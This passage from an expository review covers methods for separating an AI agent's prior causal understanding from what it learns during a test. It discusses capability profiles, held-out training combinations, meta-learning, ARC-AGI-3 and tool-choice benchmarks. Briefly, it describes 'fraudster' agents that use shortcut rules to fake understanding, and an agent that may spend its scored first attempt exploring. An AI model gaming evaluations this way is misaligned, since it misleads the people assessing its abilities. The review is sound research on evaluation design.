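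For tool use, a control task with the same route, view and movements but no need to choose a tool would help separate failures of tool choice from other failures. For example, an agent might reach the right place 50% of the time and recognise the objects 80% of the time. If these steps are independent, perfect knowledge of tools would give it a score of only 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% on the full task. A score of 38% would then be close to the best possible, while 10% would suggest that it handles the tool part correctly only a quarter of the time.

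This correction stops being useful when the other skills are very weak. If an agent can complete the movements only 5% of the time, it would fail all 12 trials more than half the time, even with perfect knowledge of tools.

### Estimating several abilities at once

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) developed a more systematic version of this idea in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. They describe each task by its demands, such as how far away the food is, and each agent by a profile of abilities, biases and unexplained noise. They infer the profile from the agent's successes and failures using a Bayesian method, which starts with a wide range of possible profiles and gives more weight to those that fit the results.

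In a simplified form, the chance that an agent reaches some visible food is

σ(navigation ability − distance) × σ(visual ability − smallness of the food),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. An ability that exceeds the demand by 1 gives a probability of 0.73, and one that falls short by 1 gives 0.27. If an agent navigates well enough by 1 but sees too poorly by 1, it succeeds about 20% of the time. Burden and colleagues multiply the two terms because good navigation can't make up for failing to see the food. The full model also includes a preference for turning left or right, and the difficulty of food that starts behind the agent.

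Burden and colleagues applied this to 68 competition entries on 69 tasks. One agent, which passed 54% of them, did worse as the food became smaller or more distant, and its profile captured this pattern. Another passed 36% with no such pattern, so the model estimated that it had low abilities and more noise. For agents with middling scores, the profiles predicted success on new tasks better than the agents' average scores did. The 69 tasks tested only simple movement towards food, so none of these results measured tool use.

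We can't check these profiles directly because nobody knows what abilities the competition agents really had. So Burden and colleagues split into two teams for a second experiment. One team invented 30 artificial agents and simulated their results on tasks about hidden objects. The other team inferred each agent's abilities without knowing how it worked. This second team described the agent correctly in about 75% of cases, and was especially good at finding a single weakness, such as poor navigation, in an agent that understood hidden objects.

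The method failed to detect agents that the first team called fraudsters. These agents used tricks such as "go to where the food was last visible", which made them look as if they understood hidden objects. An agent that always takes the longest tool is also a fraudster in this sense. An experimenter can use a profile to see that an agent failed because it couldn't steer, but can detect a rival rule only by thinking of it and including tasks where it leads to failure.

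The profiles also depended on the model including the right task features. One artificial agent understood hidden objects only when they were under cups. The model had no variable for cups, so it counted the agent's failures with objects hidden elsewhere as evidence that the agent lacked the ability altogether and was also bad with platforms. A tool test that varied length and stiffness but recorded only length could mislead in the same way.

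### Leaving one combination out of training

Burden and colleagues tried to interpret agents whose training they didn't know. In *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks*, the Obelisk Team (2025) at the Astera Institute in California controlled the training. The team chose a combination of objects that would be essential to the test and kept that combination out of every training task.

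The simulated world is a grid with creatures and blocks. Zombies chase the agent, which loses points when they touch it. "Angels" wander and kill any zombie they touch. A "killer block" is a tool the agent can carry and use once, to kill a creature or dig through a soft wall, before it disappears.

In the test, the agent starts in an open space with four zombies and one killer block. Two closed rooms each have a soft wall for a door. One room contains angels and the other contains a cow as a distraction. If the agent uses its block on a zombie, it has no defence against the other three. The best plan is to dig through the angels' door so the angels can come out and kill all four zombies, for a total of 8 points. The agent chooses how to use one tool rather than which tool to take, but it still has to predict the effects of each option.

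No training task contained zombies, angels and killer blocks together, but a task could contain any two of them. The agent could therefore learn from some tasks that angels kill zombies and from others that killer blocks open soft walls.

The agent also had a world model, a separate network that predicts the next observation from the current observation and an action. The team trained it under the same restriction. Before acting in the test, the agent made three imagined attempts of 30 steps each, choosing its own actions and receiving the predicted results. It remembered all three when it made its single real attempt. The Obelisk Team calls this kind of planning "thinking".

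### Before and after the imagined attempts

To measure what the agent would have done without thinking, the Obelisk Team replayed the actions from its first imagined attempt in a copy of the real world. The agent rarely opened the angels' door on that attempt. Over the next imagined attempts it came to favour opening it, and it scored more in the real attempt than in the first imagined one, although still well short of 8 points.

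This comparison separates what the agent did immediately from what it did after working through the consequences. If training had already taught it to open doors with angels behind them, it should have done so on the first imagined attempt.

But the size of the improvement is hard to interpret. Training adjusted the agent's weights using only rewards from the last attempt, so the agent had no reason to do well on the first. The team also selected new training tasks by how much scores differed between the first and last attempts, which favoured tasks where the agent started poorly and finished well. As training continued, first-attempt scores on the test task fell. The agent may have learned to use its first attempt to explore, even when it could have scored higher. A fairer comparison would include a second agent, trained under the same restriction but rewarded for acting well immediately.

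The Obelisk Team also tested whether the imagined results influenced the real choice. They changed how many points the agent seemed to receive in its practice attempts each time an angel killed a zombie.

| Points for each zombie killed by an angel | Chance of opening the angels' door in the real attempt |
|---|---|
| 2 (the normal value) | 86% |
| 0 | 61% |
| −4 | 25% |

The agent's weights and the real task stayed the same, so the results of the practice attempts must have caused the difference. The 61% may be reasonable, because even when the kills earn nothing, releasing the angels removes creatures that would otherwise keep hurting the agent. The 25% is harder to justify, since the agent would lose 16 points for four kills. It suggests some habit or randomness that the practice didn't remove.

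To control what the agent perceived, the team ran the practice attempts in the true simulator instead of the agent's own world model, so the agent could learn from three rehearsals with the correct physics. Its last attempt in this condition isn't strictly a first choice, because it had already seen what happens when someone opens the door. The 86% shows that the agent can use the results of practice, not that it had learned how zombies, angels and killer blocks behave together.

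When the agent used its own world model, it opened the door less often, although it still came to prefer doing so. This is the result that matters for a first choice, because the agent's predictions came entirely from earlier training. To find the weakness, the Obelisk Team tested the world model's two parts separately. One part compresses each change in the world into a short code, and the other predicts the next code. Passing true observations through the compression barely affected the agent's choices, so most of the drop in door opening came from prediction.

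The experiment also shows that the agent's causal knowledge of what would happen if the door opened came from its world model, or from the simulator when that replaced the world model. The part of the agent that chose actions could have followed a simple rule, such as "repeat whatever worked in practice".

### How much novelty this guarantees

Leaving out the combination guarantees that the agent never practised the solution. The agent also could not have learned from other objects that digging out a helper removes a threat, because only killer blocks can open the doors and angels affect nothing except zombies. If the world had also contained, say, caged dogs that chase away wolves, the agent could have learned the same plan from them, and withholding one set of objects would have been a much weaker test.

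The test is still solvable because each step involves a relation the agent could have seen in training. A killer block opens a door whether or not there are zombies nearby, and an angel kills a zombie whether or not there is a killer block. The agent has to combine these facts but doesn't need to discover a new one. If angels became dangerous whenever a killer block was in sight, the agent could not have worked that out by reasoning. The experiment therefore tests whether the agent can recombine known effects, but not whether it could recognise a functional property it had never needed before.

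A simpler kind of recombination could also produce the right choice. If the agent had learned to move towards angels when zombies are near, and to use a killer block on any soft wall in its way, it would open the angels' door without predicting what the angels would do next. That explanation is unlikely for this agent, given how rarely it made this choice on its first imagined attempt and the effect of changing the points. Success on a held-out combination alone would not have ruled it out.

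The Obelisk Team reports 5,000 runs of the test, but all have the same basic layout, with the two rooms sometimes swapped. These runs give a precise estimate of how the agent behaves in one problem but don't show how often it would solve others. The world has eight basic kinds of creature and block, which make 56 possible sets of three. Many of those sets wouldn't make an interesting problem, but an experimenter could pick several that do, train a new agent with each one left out, and measure how often the agents solve the problem left out of their training.

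## Learning within the episode and how to separate it from prior understanding

The agent that released the angels chose better after three rehearsals, although its weights did not change. Many agents can improve this way during a test by trying something and remembering what happened. An agent that began the test knowing nothing about tools can end with nearly the same score as one that understood them from the start.

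### How a network learns while its weights stay fixed

Besides their weights, many networks have a memory that changes from step to step. In a recurrent network, this memory is a list of numbers, h, which the network recalculates at every step t:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}).

Here o is what the agent currently observes, a is its last action and r is the last reward. The weights determine the function f, and the agent's next action depends on h. If the rope has just buckled, h differs from what it would have been if the rope had worked, so the same weights can lead to a different choice. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, instead keeps its earlier inputs and refers back to them. For a language model, those inputs are the text in its context, which can include its own failed attempts.

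Ordinary training can produce this kind of learning without anybody programming it. Suppose each training episode has ten problems with the same three tools. One tool works throughout the episode, but the trainer picks it at random for each episode. An agent that always takes the tube is right in a third of episodes, and no fixed preference can do better. An agent whose next choice depends on its last result gets far more reward, so training strengthens the connections that carry results into memory and from memory to the next choice. After training, the weights contain the procedure "keep what worked and drop what failed", and the memory records which tool worked in the current episode. If the tube had worked in every training episode, the agent could have stored the answer in its weights and would not have needed a memory.

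Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe an outer loop that adjusts the weights during training and an inner loop that runs in the network's activations and can continue after the weights are frozen. According to the review *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), the inner loop can behave as if it uses a model of the environment even when the outer loop only reinforces rewarded actions. So we can't tell from how an agent was trained what kind of learning it does during a test.

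### What remembering failures is worth

Suppose one of three tools works, and an agent knows nothing about tools but never repeats a failed choice. It succeeds on the first attempt with probability 1/3. If it fails, it chooses between the two remaining tools and succeeds with probability 1/2, which brings its chance of success within two attempts to 2/3. If it fails again, only the working tool is left.

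| Chance of having succeeded | By attempt 1 | By attempt 2 | By attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect causal model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Knows nothing, remembers failures | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Knows nothing, remembers nothing | 33% | 56% | 70% |

If the experimenter counts a problem as solved when the agent succeeds within three tries, the first two agents get the same score. The agent with the perfect model is three times as likely as the other to succeed on the first try, but only 1.5 times as likely to succeed within two.

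Scoring only the first choice in each problem doesn't separate prior understanding from learning within the episode if the same tool keeps working and the agent keeps its memory between problems. Suppose there are ten successive problems. The ignorant agent has a one in three chance of choosing correctly in the first. It then keeps trying until it finds the working tool, and chooses that tool first in the other nine. On average, (1/3 + 9)/10 = 93% of its first choices are correct.

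| Arrangement of the ten problems | Correct first choices by an agent that knows nothing |
|---|---|
| Same tool works, repeated attempts, memory kept | 93% |
| Same tool works, one attempt per problem, memory kept | 90% |
| Same tool works, one attempt per problem, memory cleared | 33% |
| Same tool works, one attempt per problem, results hidden | 33% |
| Working tool varies at random, memory kept | 33% |

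The last three arrangements have the same average but aren't equally good. If the same one of the three tools always works, an agent with an arbitrary but fixed preference for one tool has a one in three chance of getting all ten choices right, so ten correct choices provide little more evidence than one. If the working tool varies at random, an agent that guesses has only a 1 in 59,049 chance of getting all ten right.

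### Finding out what causes what during the test

Agents can learn more within an episode than which object gives a reward. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a recurrent network on systems of five variables, one of which was always hidden. The computer drew a new system for each episode, in which each variable could raise, lower or leave unchanged the ones after it. For four steps, the agent picked variables and observed the resulting values, without reward. In the quiz that followed, the computer set one variable to −5 and showed the agent which one. The agent then selected a variable and received its value as the reward. The test used 408 systems that the network had not seen in training, even in relabelled form, and the network's weights were frozen.

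In one version of the experiment, picking a variable set it to 5 from outside. In another, picking a variable only showed the agent a case where that variable happened to be 5.

With real interventions, an agent can do well by remembering its four results and reversing them, without working out how the variables connect. The effects are proportional, so the variable that fell furthest when the agent set X to 5 should rise furthest when the computer sets X to −5.

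The same rule leads to mistakes when the agent can only look. If A lowers B, then A is mostly low when B is high. Reversing this suggests that A will be high when the computer forces B down, but forcing B down does nothing to A. Dasgupta and colleagues calculated the best possible score for an agent that knows every correlation exactly but nothing about causes. The trained agent, which could choose which cases to look at, beat that score. It did better only in quizzes where the forced variable had causes of its own, because those are the quizzes where correlations mislead.

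By the definition used here, the agent had a causal model of the system when it took the quiz. But it can't have had one when the episode began, because the computer had only just drawn the system at random. Although the quiz allows only one choice, the agent learned everything specific to the system in its answer during the episode. The same problem arises when an experimenter lets an agent explore a room before its one scored choice, since that choice may reflect what the agent learned while exploring rather than what it understood beforehand.

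In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent without reward, only by having it imitate an expert program. The program altered each of five variables in turn, then took the best action for raising a named target. In the training examples, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly, but in the hardest test, D was the best variable to alter to raise E.

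The agent came close to the best possible reward. Lampinen and colleagues also compared its choices with those of an expert and four simpler strategies, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value of the target, or following correlations. Its choices matched the expert's most closely. The agent had to experiment during the test because watching the variables was not enough. In a harder version with ten variables, of which only five mattered in each episode, the agent experimented on the right five even when it had never encountered that set before.

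If an agent can experiment first, it may discover a causal link during the episode even though the link was kept out of training. Its use of the link therefore doesn't guarantee that it reasoned from earlier knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar ability in Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. When its prompt contained a few examples of experiments with explanations, it could apply the experimental strategy to new cases.

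### An agent scored trial by trial

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) scores an agent in a way that separates what it already knew from what it learns during a task. The team trained the agent, called AdA, in a simulated world where objects can transform when they meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish and leave a purple cube. These rules are often hidden, so the agent has to discover them. The world resets after each trial of 10 to 40 seconds, but the agent keeps its memory until the last trial of the task ends.

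The team gave AdA between 1 and 13 trials on each new task and scored only the last one. They treated the score with a single trial as a measure of generalisation, and any improvement with more trials as adaptation. Extra trials improved the score on over 80% of the tasks, and the gain from one trial to two was particularly large. Human players improved at a similar pace on 30 tasks that the team designed by hand.

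However, AdA can try several pairs of objects in one trial, and the team describes it doing so, so even the single-trial score includes some learning. When the rule is hidden, AdA cannot identify the right pair from prior understanding. The starting layout is the same in every trial, apart from the direction the agent faces, so AdA could sometimes improve by repeating a route that worked. Moving the objects between trials would show whether it had learned the rule or only the route.

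People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not, including Spacer Tool, in which the player has to use one object to move another. The Adaptive Agents Team notes that this situation is extremely rare in AdA's world. How quickly an agent learns in a test can depend on whether it has practised similar problems, so slow learning is weak evidence that the agent lacks causal models in general.

### With and without experiments in INTERPHYRE

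*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what an agent already understands separately from what it learns while working on a problem. Its test, INTERPHYRE, is a set of two-dimensional physics puzzles. The player chooses the size and position of a red ball, the simulation runs, and the ball has to set off the right chain of events. INTERPHYRE resembles the Virtual Tools game, except that it has only one kind of tool.

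The tests focused on two levels, Catapult and Pass the Parcel, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first solved nothing. Sonnet could then inspect the scene and run trial simulations for up to 25 turns per puzzle. In a further condition, a language model turned the records of earlier attempts into short written "skills", which Sonnet had in its context when it faced new versions of the puzzle, and its weights stayed the same throughout.

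| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Catapult | Pass the Parcel |
|---|---|---|
| No experiments and no skills | 0% | 0% |
| Experiments only | 11% | 20% |
| Experiments and skills from the same level | 82.7% | 96% |

A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, went from 6% and 0% on the two levels to 100% and 76% with experiments and skills.

Chandra and colleagues also kept the skills fixed and varied how much Sonnet could find out during the test. These figures are averages over the two levels.

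| What Sonnet had besides the skills | Solved |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 19% |
| No feedback, but longer reasoning | 45% |
| Only whether each attempt succeeded | 90% |
| Full simulation tools | 91% |

The 19% and 45% are close to first-choice scores because Sonnet got no feedback from the new puzzle. When it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, the higher score rose from 45% to 90%. A reader could not tell from the 90% alone how much of it Sonnet would have managed at its first attempt.

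One run on Catapult, with the target at position 3.50, shows what the skills contributed. Following the skills, Sonnet tried a drop height of −0.5, and the ball landed too far away, at 4.78. It then raised the drop to 0, and the ball landed behind the catapult, at −0.92. One skill included a warning that small adjustments won't work after a jump like this, and another included advice to try the midpoint. From −0.25, the ball landed at 3.29, which was close enough. These skills are largely advice on how to search, so an agent could follow them successfully without being able to predict where any particular drop would land.

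The skills also count as prior exposure, since they came from other versions of the same level. Their content mattered, though. On a different level, Sonnet solved 50% of puzzles with the right skills, 12% with none, and 9.3% with skills of similar length from the wrong level.

To test transfer, Chandra and colleagues combined skills from three easier levels, without using any attempts at Catapult. With these skills, Sonnet solved 44% of the Catapult puzzles, compared with 11% from experiments alone. This is better evidence that something general carried over. But Sonnet could apparently still experiment on each puzzle, so the 44% doesn't measure how often its first attempts succeeded. The skills might have improved its predictions, or only how it searched for solutions.

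### A test of fast learning

ARC-AGI-3 is designed to measure learning during the test, using small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people take. In an earlier preview, the organisers ranked agents by the number of levels they completed and used the number of actions to break ties (*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, 2025). Each new level introduced new mechanics. A player has little basis for its first move in an unfamiliar game, so a poor start doesn't show poor understanding, and a player that solves the game efficiently may have learned the rules while playing.

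Scores rose quickly in 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With a software layer adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and took 51.7% fewer actions per level than people, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026). The most recent figures, from Faisal's December news report *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), are 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, again with special software, and 72.56% for the winner of that year's competition.

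GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ by 37 percentage points because of the software around the model. An earlier result suggests that memory can account for much of such a gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could retain its earlier reasoning and compress old material to make room. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

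Naming the model therefore does not fully describe what the experimenter tested in a tool test. Two laboratories could give the same model the same three tools, let it try repeatedly, and get very different scores because one laboratory discarded the model's reasoning after each attempt. Their first-choice scores should differ much less if the instructions and the time for thought are the same.

### Remedies and what they cost

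The most direct way to rule out learning within the episode is to allow only one irreversible choice. The agent takes a tool, the episode ends, and the experimenter starts a new copy with an empty memory for the next run. But each run yields only one right or wrong answer, and in a task like the Virtual Tools game, an agent that understands the tools may still miss.

An agent used to several attempts may also spend its first one exploring, as the agent with the angels perhaps did. The test is fairer if training includes episodes with only one attempt and the agent can tell when it is in one. AdA was trained on a mix of series of one to six trials, and its inputs included information about the trial. When given a single trial, it did as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so training with several attempts need not make an agent worse on its first.

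Hiding the outcomes lets the experimenter collect more choices per run. The experimenter can let the agent choose a tool for each of several problems and carry out the choices later, much as the children in the container experiment picked all their objects before using any. This is harder with an agent that receives a reward signal at every step. A network like the one Dasgupta and colleagues used takes its previous reward as an input. If the experimenter sends a zero to withhold the reward, the network may respond as if the tool had failed and switch tools. A separate signal for "no result yet" would avoid this, but the agent would need to have been trained with it.

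Experimenters can easily clear a software agent's memory between problems, which they can't do with a crow, but it is difficult to find everything that needs clearing. Besides the network's internal state, there may be a transcript, a file of notes, a bank of skills, or reasoning that the model's provider stores. The room can also hold information about earlier attempts if the rejected rope is still lying where the agent dropped it. Clearing everything also removes what the agent legitimately found out, such as that the rope sags when nudged, so if the test allows inspection, the agent has to inspect the objects again after each reset.

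An experimenter can instead leave the memory alone and shuffle the feedback, so that results no longer depend on which tool the agent took. In the ten problems with the same working tool, the ignorant agent's score would fall from 93% to about 33%. On one level, Chandra and colleagues similarly shuffled the scores that ranked the written skills. Sonnet then solved fewer puzzles, although all the skills were still in the bank.

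Shuffling the feedback shows whether an agent was using its results, but it also lowers the scores of sensible agents. An agent that correctly expects stiff tools to work should become less confident after seeing several fail, so a lower score under shuffled feedback doesn't prove that the agent had no prior understanding. First choices made before any feedback should be the same with shuffled and unshuffled feedback, so the experimenter can compare them to check that nothing else has changed.

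Plotting scores by attempt requires no change to the task. The curve's starting height reflects the agent's prior understanding, along with luck and bias, and its rise reflects what the agent learned during the episode, as in the drop-by-drop records of the birds. It helps to plot the success rate on each attempt among runs that have not yet succeeded. An ignorant agent that remembers its failures succeeds at rates of 1/3, 1/2 and 1 on its three attempts, while one without memory stays at 1/3.

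When success is plotted by attempt, the later points come from fewer runs, because runs that have already succeeded drop out. If 80 of 100 runs succeed at the first attempt, only 20 remain for the second, and those may be the hardest versions of the problem. The experimenter also has to define an attempt narrowly, because the first point on a curve plotted by trial, like AdA's, can include several attempts.

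### First trial or first few

Shanahan and colleagues accept success after a few trials, but in the same article they quote a stricter standard from the psychologist Shettleworth. Writing about tests with hidden objects, she considers "immediate accurate performance in a novel situation" necessary to rule out that an animal is generalising from previously rewarded behaviour.

Shanahan and colleagues cite rooks that passed new versions of the trap tube as an example of success within a few trials. But a tube has only two ends, so if the arrangement stays the same, a bird that switches ends after losing its food will succeed on the second attempt, even if it understands nothing about traps.

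Shanahan and colleagues rule out further training, but an agent like AdA can learn from its failures without it. Their requirement about earlier training helps more. They would be unconvinced by an agent trained to find things in one style of container and tested on another, noting that psychologists designed these tests to detect abilities an animal already has. They would prefer to train the agent on an entirely different task involving hidden objects. An agent meta-trained on thousands of three-tool problems would not meet that standard, even if the tools in the test were new.

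The effect of allowing a few extra attempts depends on the number of tools. An agent that knows nothing about the tools but remembers its failures has an m/n chance of finding the one working tool among n within m attempts. With three attempts, it is certain to succeed if there are three tools but has a 15% chance if there are 20. In the second case, an agent that always knew which tools to try first would be almost seven times as likely to succeed within three attempts. The few-trial standard is therefore reasonable when there are many tools and the agent can't rule out many of them at once.

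Shettleworth's standard is the right one for judging what the agent understood before the test. Meeting it is necessary but not sufficient to show understanding, since luck or resemblance to familiar tools can also produce an accurate first choice. If the question is whether the agent can form a causal model when given a chance, scoring only the first attempt discards the relevant evidence, as Loissel and colleagues argued about children.

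### Whether fast learning shows a causal model

An agent can find a working tool after only one or two failures without understanding why it works. Suppose that 16 tools cover every combination of two colours, two lengths, two stiffnesses and two weights, and that only one of these features determines whether a tool works. An agent that doesn't know which feature matters has an even chance of choosing a working tool on its first attempt. If it fails, it can choose the tool that differs from the first in all four features, which must work. The agent therefore always succeeds within two attempts, but any of the four features could still explain the results it has seen.

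The next problem can reveal the difference. Suppose stiffness matters, and the agent must choose between a tool that shares only its stiffness with the successful one and a tool that shares everything except its stiffness. The agent with four explanations should choose the second tool, because three of the four favour it, and that tool will fail. An agent that has worked out that stiffness matters will choose the first. *PotARCin* (2026) applies a similar idea to the older ARC puzzles, which give a few examples of a transformation and ask for one more output. It tests whether a model that infers the rule can reuse it in closely related puzzles. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) also treats the ARC tests as a way to study transfer between variations of a task and revision in light of new evidence.

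In the experiments by Dasgupta and by Lampinen, fast learning is good evidence of a causal model, because the agents had to use what they found in a way that correlations alone didn't support. But the agents formed that model during the episode. They started with a strategy for finding causes, which is a kind of causal knowledge but doesn't include the fact that stiff things push and limp things buckle.

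An agent with that kind of specific knowledge should learn faster when stiffness determines the result than when an arbitrary cue such as colour does. Taylor and colleagues tried this comparison with crows. The knowledge should usually affect the agent's first choices too, because an agent that thinks stiffness is nine times as likely to matter as colour has reason to take the stiff tool straight away. If its first choices are at chance and it then learns quickly, it may have expected some feature to matter without knowing which value would work.

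Meta-training could also make an agent learn faster from stiffness than from colour if stiffness decided the result in most of its training problems and colour in few. To rule this out, an experimenter could train an agent where colour and stiffness determine the reward equally often, but only stiffness affects how objects move. If the agent still learned faster from stiffness in a new raking problem, the frequency of past rewards could not explain it. A more likely explanation would be that the agent had seen how stiff and limp objects move.

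## Language and vision models choosing everyday objects as tools

An experimenter can test a language model's first choice with a written question that describes a task and lists some objects. The model only has to name an object, whereas the language models in the Animal-AI arena also had to steer. Starting a new conversation for each question prevents the model from learning from earlier results, but it is much harder to find out what the model read during training.

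### When the usual tool is missing

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, gave children, adults and language models problems in which the usual tool was missing. In one, someone has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a mug sleeve, and the options are a coffee lid, a plant pot and a succulent. The lid goes with coffee cups but won't protect a hand. The plant pot will, though it looks nothing like a sleeve, and the succulent is irrelevant. Yiu and colleagues call this the innovation task. In their imitation task, they offered the same objects and asked which went best with the usual tool.

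They tested 42 children aged 3 to 7 and 30 adults. The scores below for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 come from a follow-up by Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), *Reasoning about Affordances*.

| | Imitation | Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 58.9% |

The imitation task is a useful control for object recognition. GPT-4 did about as well as adults at saying which objects belong together, so its lower innovation score probably wasn't due to a failure to recognise the objects. In the innovation task, an agent that chooses by association picks the lid, which is wrong. But an agent that only ruled out the lid and guessed between the other two objects would score 50%, and GPT-3.5 scored only slightly higher.

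Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for this kind of innovation. They see language models, like print or internet search, as a technology for passing on what people already know, and they think finding a new use for an object depends on contact with the world.

Gjerde and colleagues object that the scores don't support this conclusion. GPT-4 scored 9.3 percentage points below the children, but the children scored 10.5 points below the adults, and nobody took that to mean that children struggle to innovate. The objection is a good one, because a gap of this size shows that one group does worse, but not that it lacks an ability the other has.

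### Twenty new problems

Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems and added a second associated object to each. When the task is to drive in a nail without a hammer, for example, the options are a screwdriver and a saw, which are associated with hammers, a saucepan, which is heavy, hard and flat enough to work, and an irrelevant object.

In the first experiment, 100 people averaged about 86%. GPT-4o scored about 74% when it could reply only with an object's name, and 85% when it was instructed to assess each object before choosing. The second experiment had 296 people and two more models. Some people and models chose from nine objects instead of four, and others saw pictures of the four objects. The last two rows of the table are calculations for comparison.

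| | Four objects, in words | Nine objects, in words | Four objects, in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2% | 79.1% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 71.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o, assessing each object first | 86.0% | – | 83.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 65.3% | 47.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assessing each object first | 81.0% | – | 59.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0% | 32.3% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 35.3% | – |
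| Guessing | 25% | 11% | 25% |
| Rejecting associated objects, then guessing | 50% | 20% | 50% |

With four objects, the two older models did no better than an agent that rejects the associated objects and guesses between the other two. The nine-object version has four associated objects and four irrelevant ones, so the same rule picks the right object only one time in five. GPT-4o's 71% with nine objects is therefore better evidence than its 81% with four that its choices depended on what the objects could do.

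Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose well when it read the names of the objects and much worse when it saw pictures of them. Its low score with pictures therefore reflects how it handled images more than its knowledge of tools.

Gjerde and colleagues found no significant difference between people and GPT-4o when the model assessed each object first. But they had only 20 problems, so the gap between 86.0% and 88.2% amounts to less than half a problem. They treated each run of a model as a separate participant, which they admit is not strictly accurate. As with the Obelisk Team's 5,000 runs of one layout, extra runs of the same problems don't show how a model would do on others.

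The written answers show where the older models went wrong. In one problem, the right tool for carrying water without a glass is a swimming cap. GPT-3.5 rejected the cap because it keeps water out, though the same property would keep water in. GPT-3.5 chose correctly in 10% of its attempts, and GPT-4o in all of its own.

Both GPT models did badly when asked to choose a tool for cutting a cucumber into cubes without a knife. They chose a peeler and rejected a ruler as not sharp enough, while 80% of people chose the ruler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to learn how a thin, hard edge behaves on soft food without handling such things. When people were asked how they had solved the problems, 65% said they had pictured the scene and 23% that they had reasoned about the objects' properties.

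### The right object but the wrong part

An agent can choose the right object but have the wrong idea of how to use it. In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) therefore also asked models to name a part of the object and explain how they would use it. For example, if the task is to open a taped box without a knife, a key works only because its hard, jagged edge can cut the tape.

They used GPT-5.2 to build a catalogue of about 3,800 household objects with 26,000 parts, recording each part's shape, material, condition and possible uses. To create a task, they started from one use of one part and had the model write a problem that called for it. A language model then compared the intended answer with the alternatives. If it found a better solution, they discarded the task or removed the rival object. This produced about 14,000 tasks. The ten models they tested could read a description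 of every object and part, but not the list of uses.

| | Right object | Right object and part |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 51% | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 18% |
| People | 45% | 15% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that models can often find a plausible object but fail to identify the part and the physical mechanism that make it work. The models named the right part in 19 of the 51 cases (about 37%) where they had found the right object. Guessing the part would succeed about one time in seven, since the catalogue has about seven parts per object.

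The human scores make the low totals hard to interpret. Ten people with a background in science or engineering worked on 100 of the tasks and scored 15%, worse than the average model. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the effort of keeping track of so many written descriptions. People surely know what cuts tape, so their low score can't mean that they lack causal knowledge of household objects, and a model's score of 19% is no better evidence that the model lacks it.

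The answer key may be part of the difficulty. The language model checked whether each alternative would work, but it also compared how accessible, safe and common the solutions were, and how willing a person would be to use them. A part that would work but seemed slightly less convenient therefore counts as wrong. Human reviewers rated the intended answers 3.6 out of 5 for persuasiveness.

However, many of the errors look like failures of physical reasoning. Qian and colleagues used another language model to classify a sample of wrong answers. The most common error was choosing an object with the wrong shape, material or mechanics for the job. Models also often attributed features to objects that didn't have them.

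Qwen3-32B found the right part more often than GPT-5.2, but its explanations of how the part's properties made it work scored 3.0 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for GPT-5.2. The comparison is not quite fair because it covers only the tasks that each model got right, and GPT-5.2 may have been right on easier ones.

Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested a version with pictures in *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models*. Models saw an image of a scene and could request close-ups before answering. GPT-5.4 chose the right object in 43.5% of the 333 tasks, and got both the object and the part right in 19.2%. The best model without special training got both right in 24.0%. In more than half of its correct answers, GPT-5.4 had not requested a close-up of the part it named. It may have seen enough in the first image or relied on what it already knew about such objects.

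Training on tasks that shared no scenes, objects or parts with the test raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, from 15.6% to 41.7%. The model can't have memorised the answers from that training. But the training and test tasks came from the same catalogue and procedure, so it may have learned what sort of answer the procedure favours. Scores on a test that someone else built differently would help to show whether it did.

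### A robot that experiments on imaginary tools

*Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system called ToolAnalogy that identifies which properties of a tool matter by changing them. The robot can already do a task with one tool, such as pulling a puck towards itself with a toy hockey stick. When that tool is missing, it has to choose a replacement from objects such as a crowbar, a selfie stick and a walking cane.

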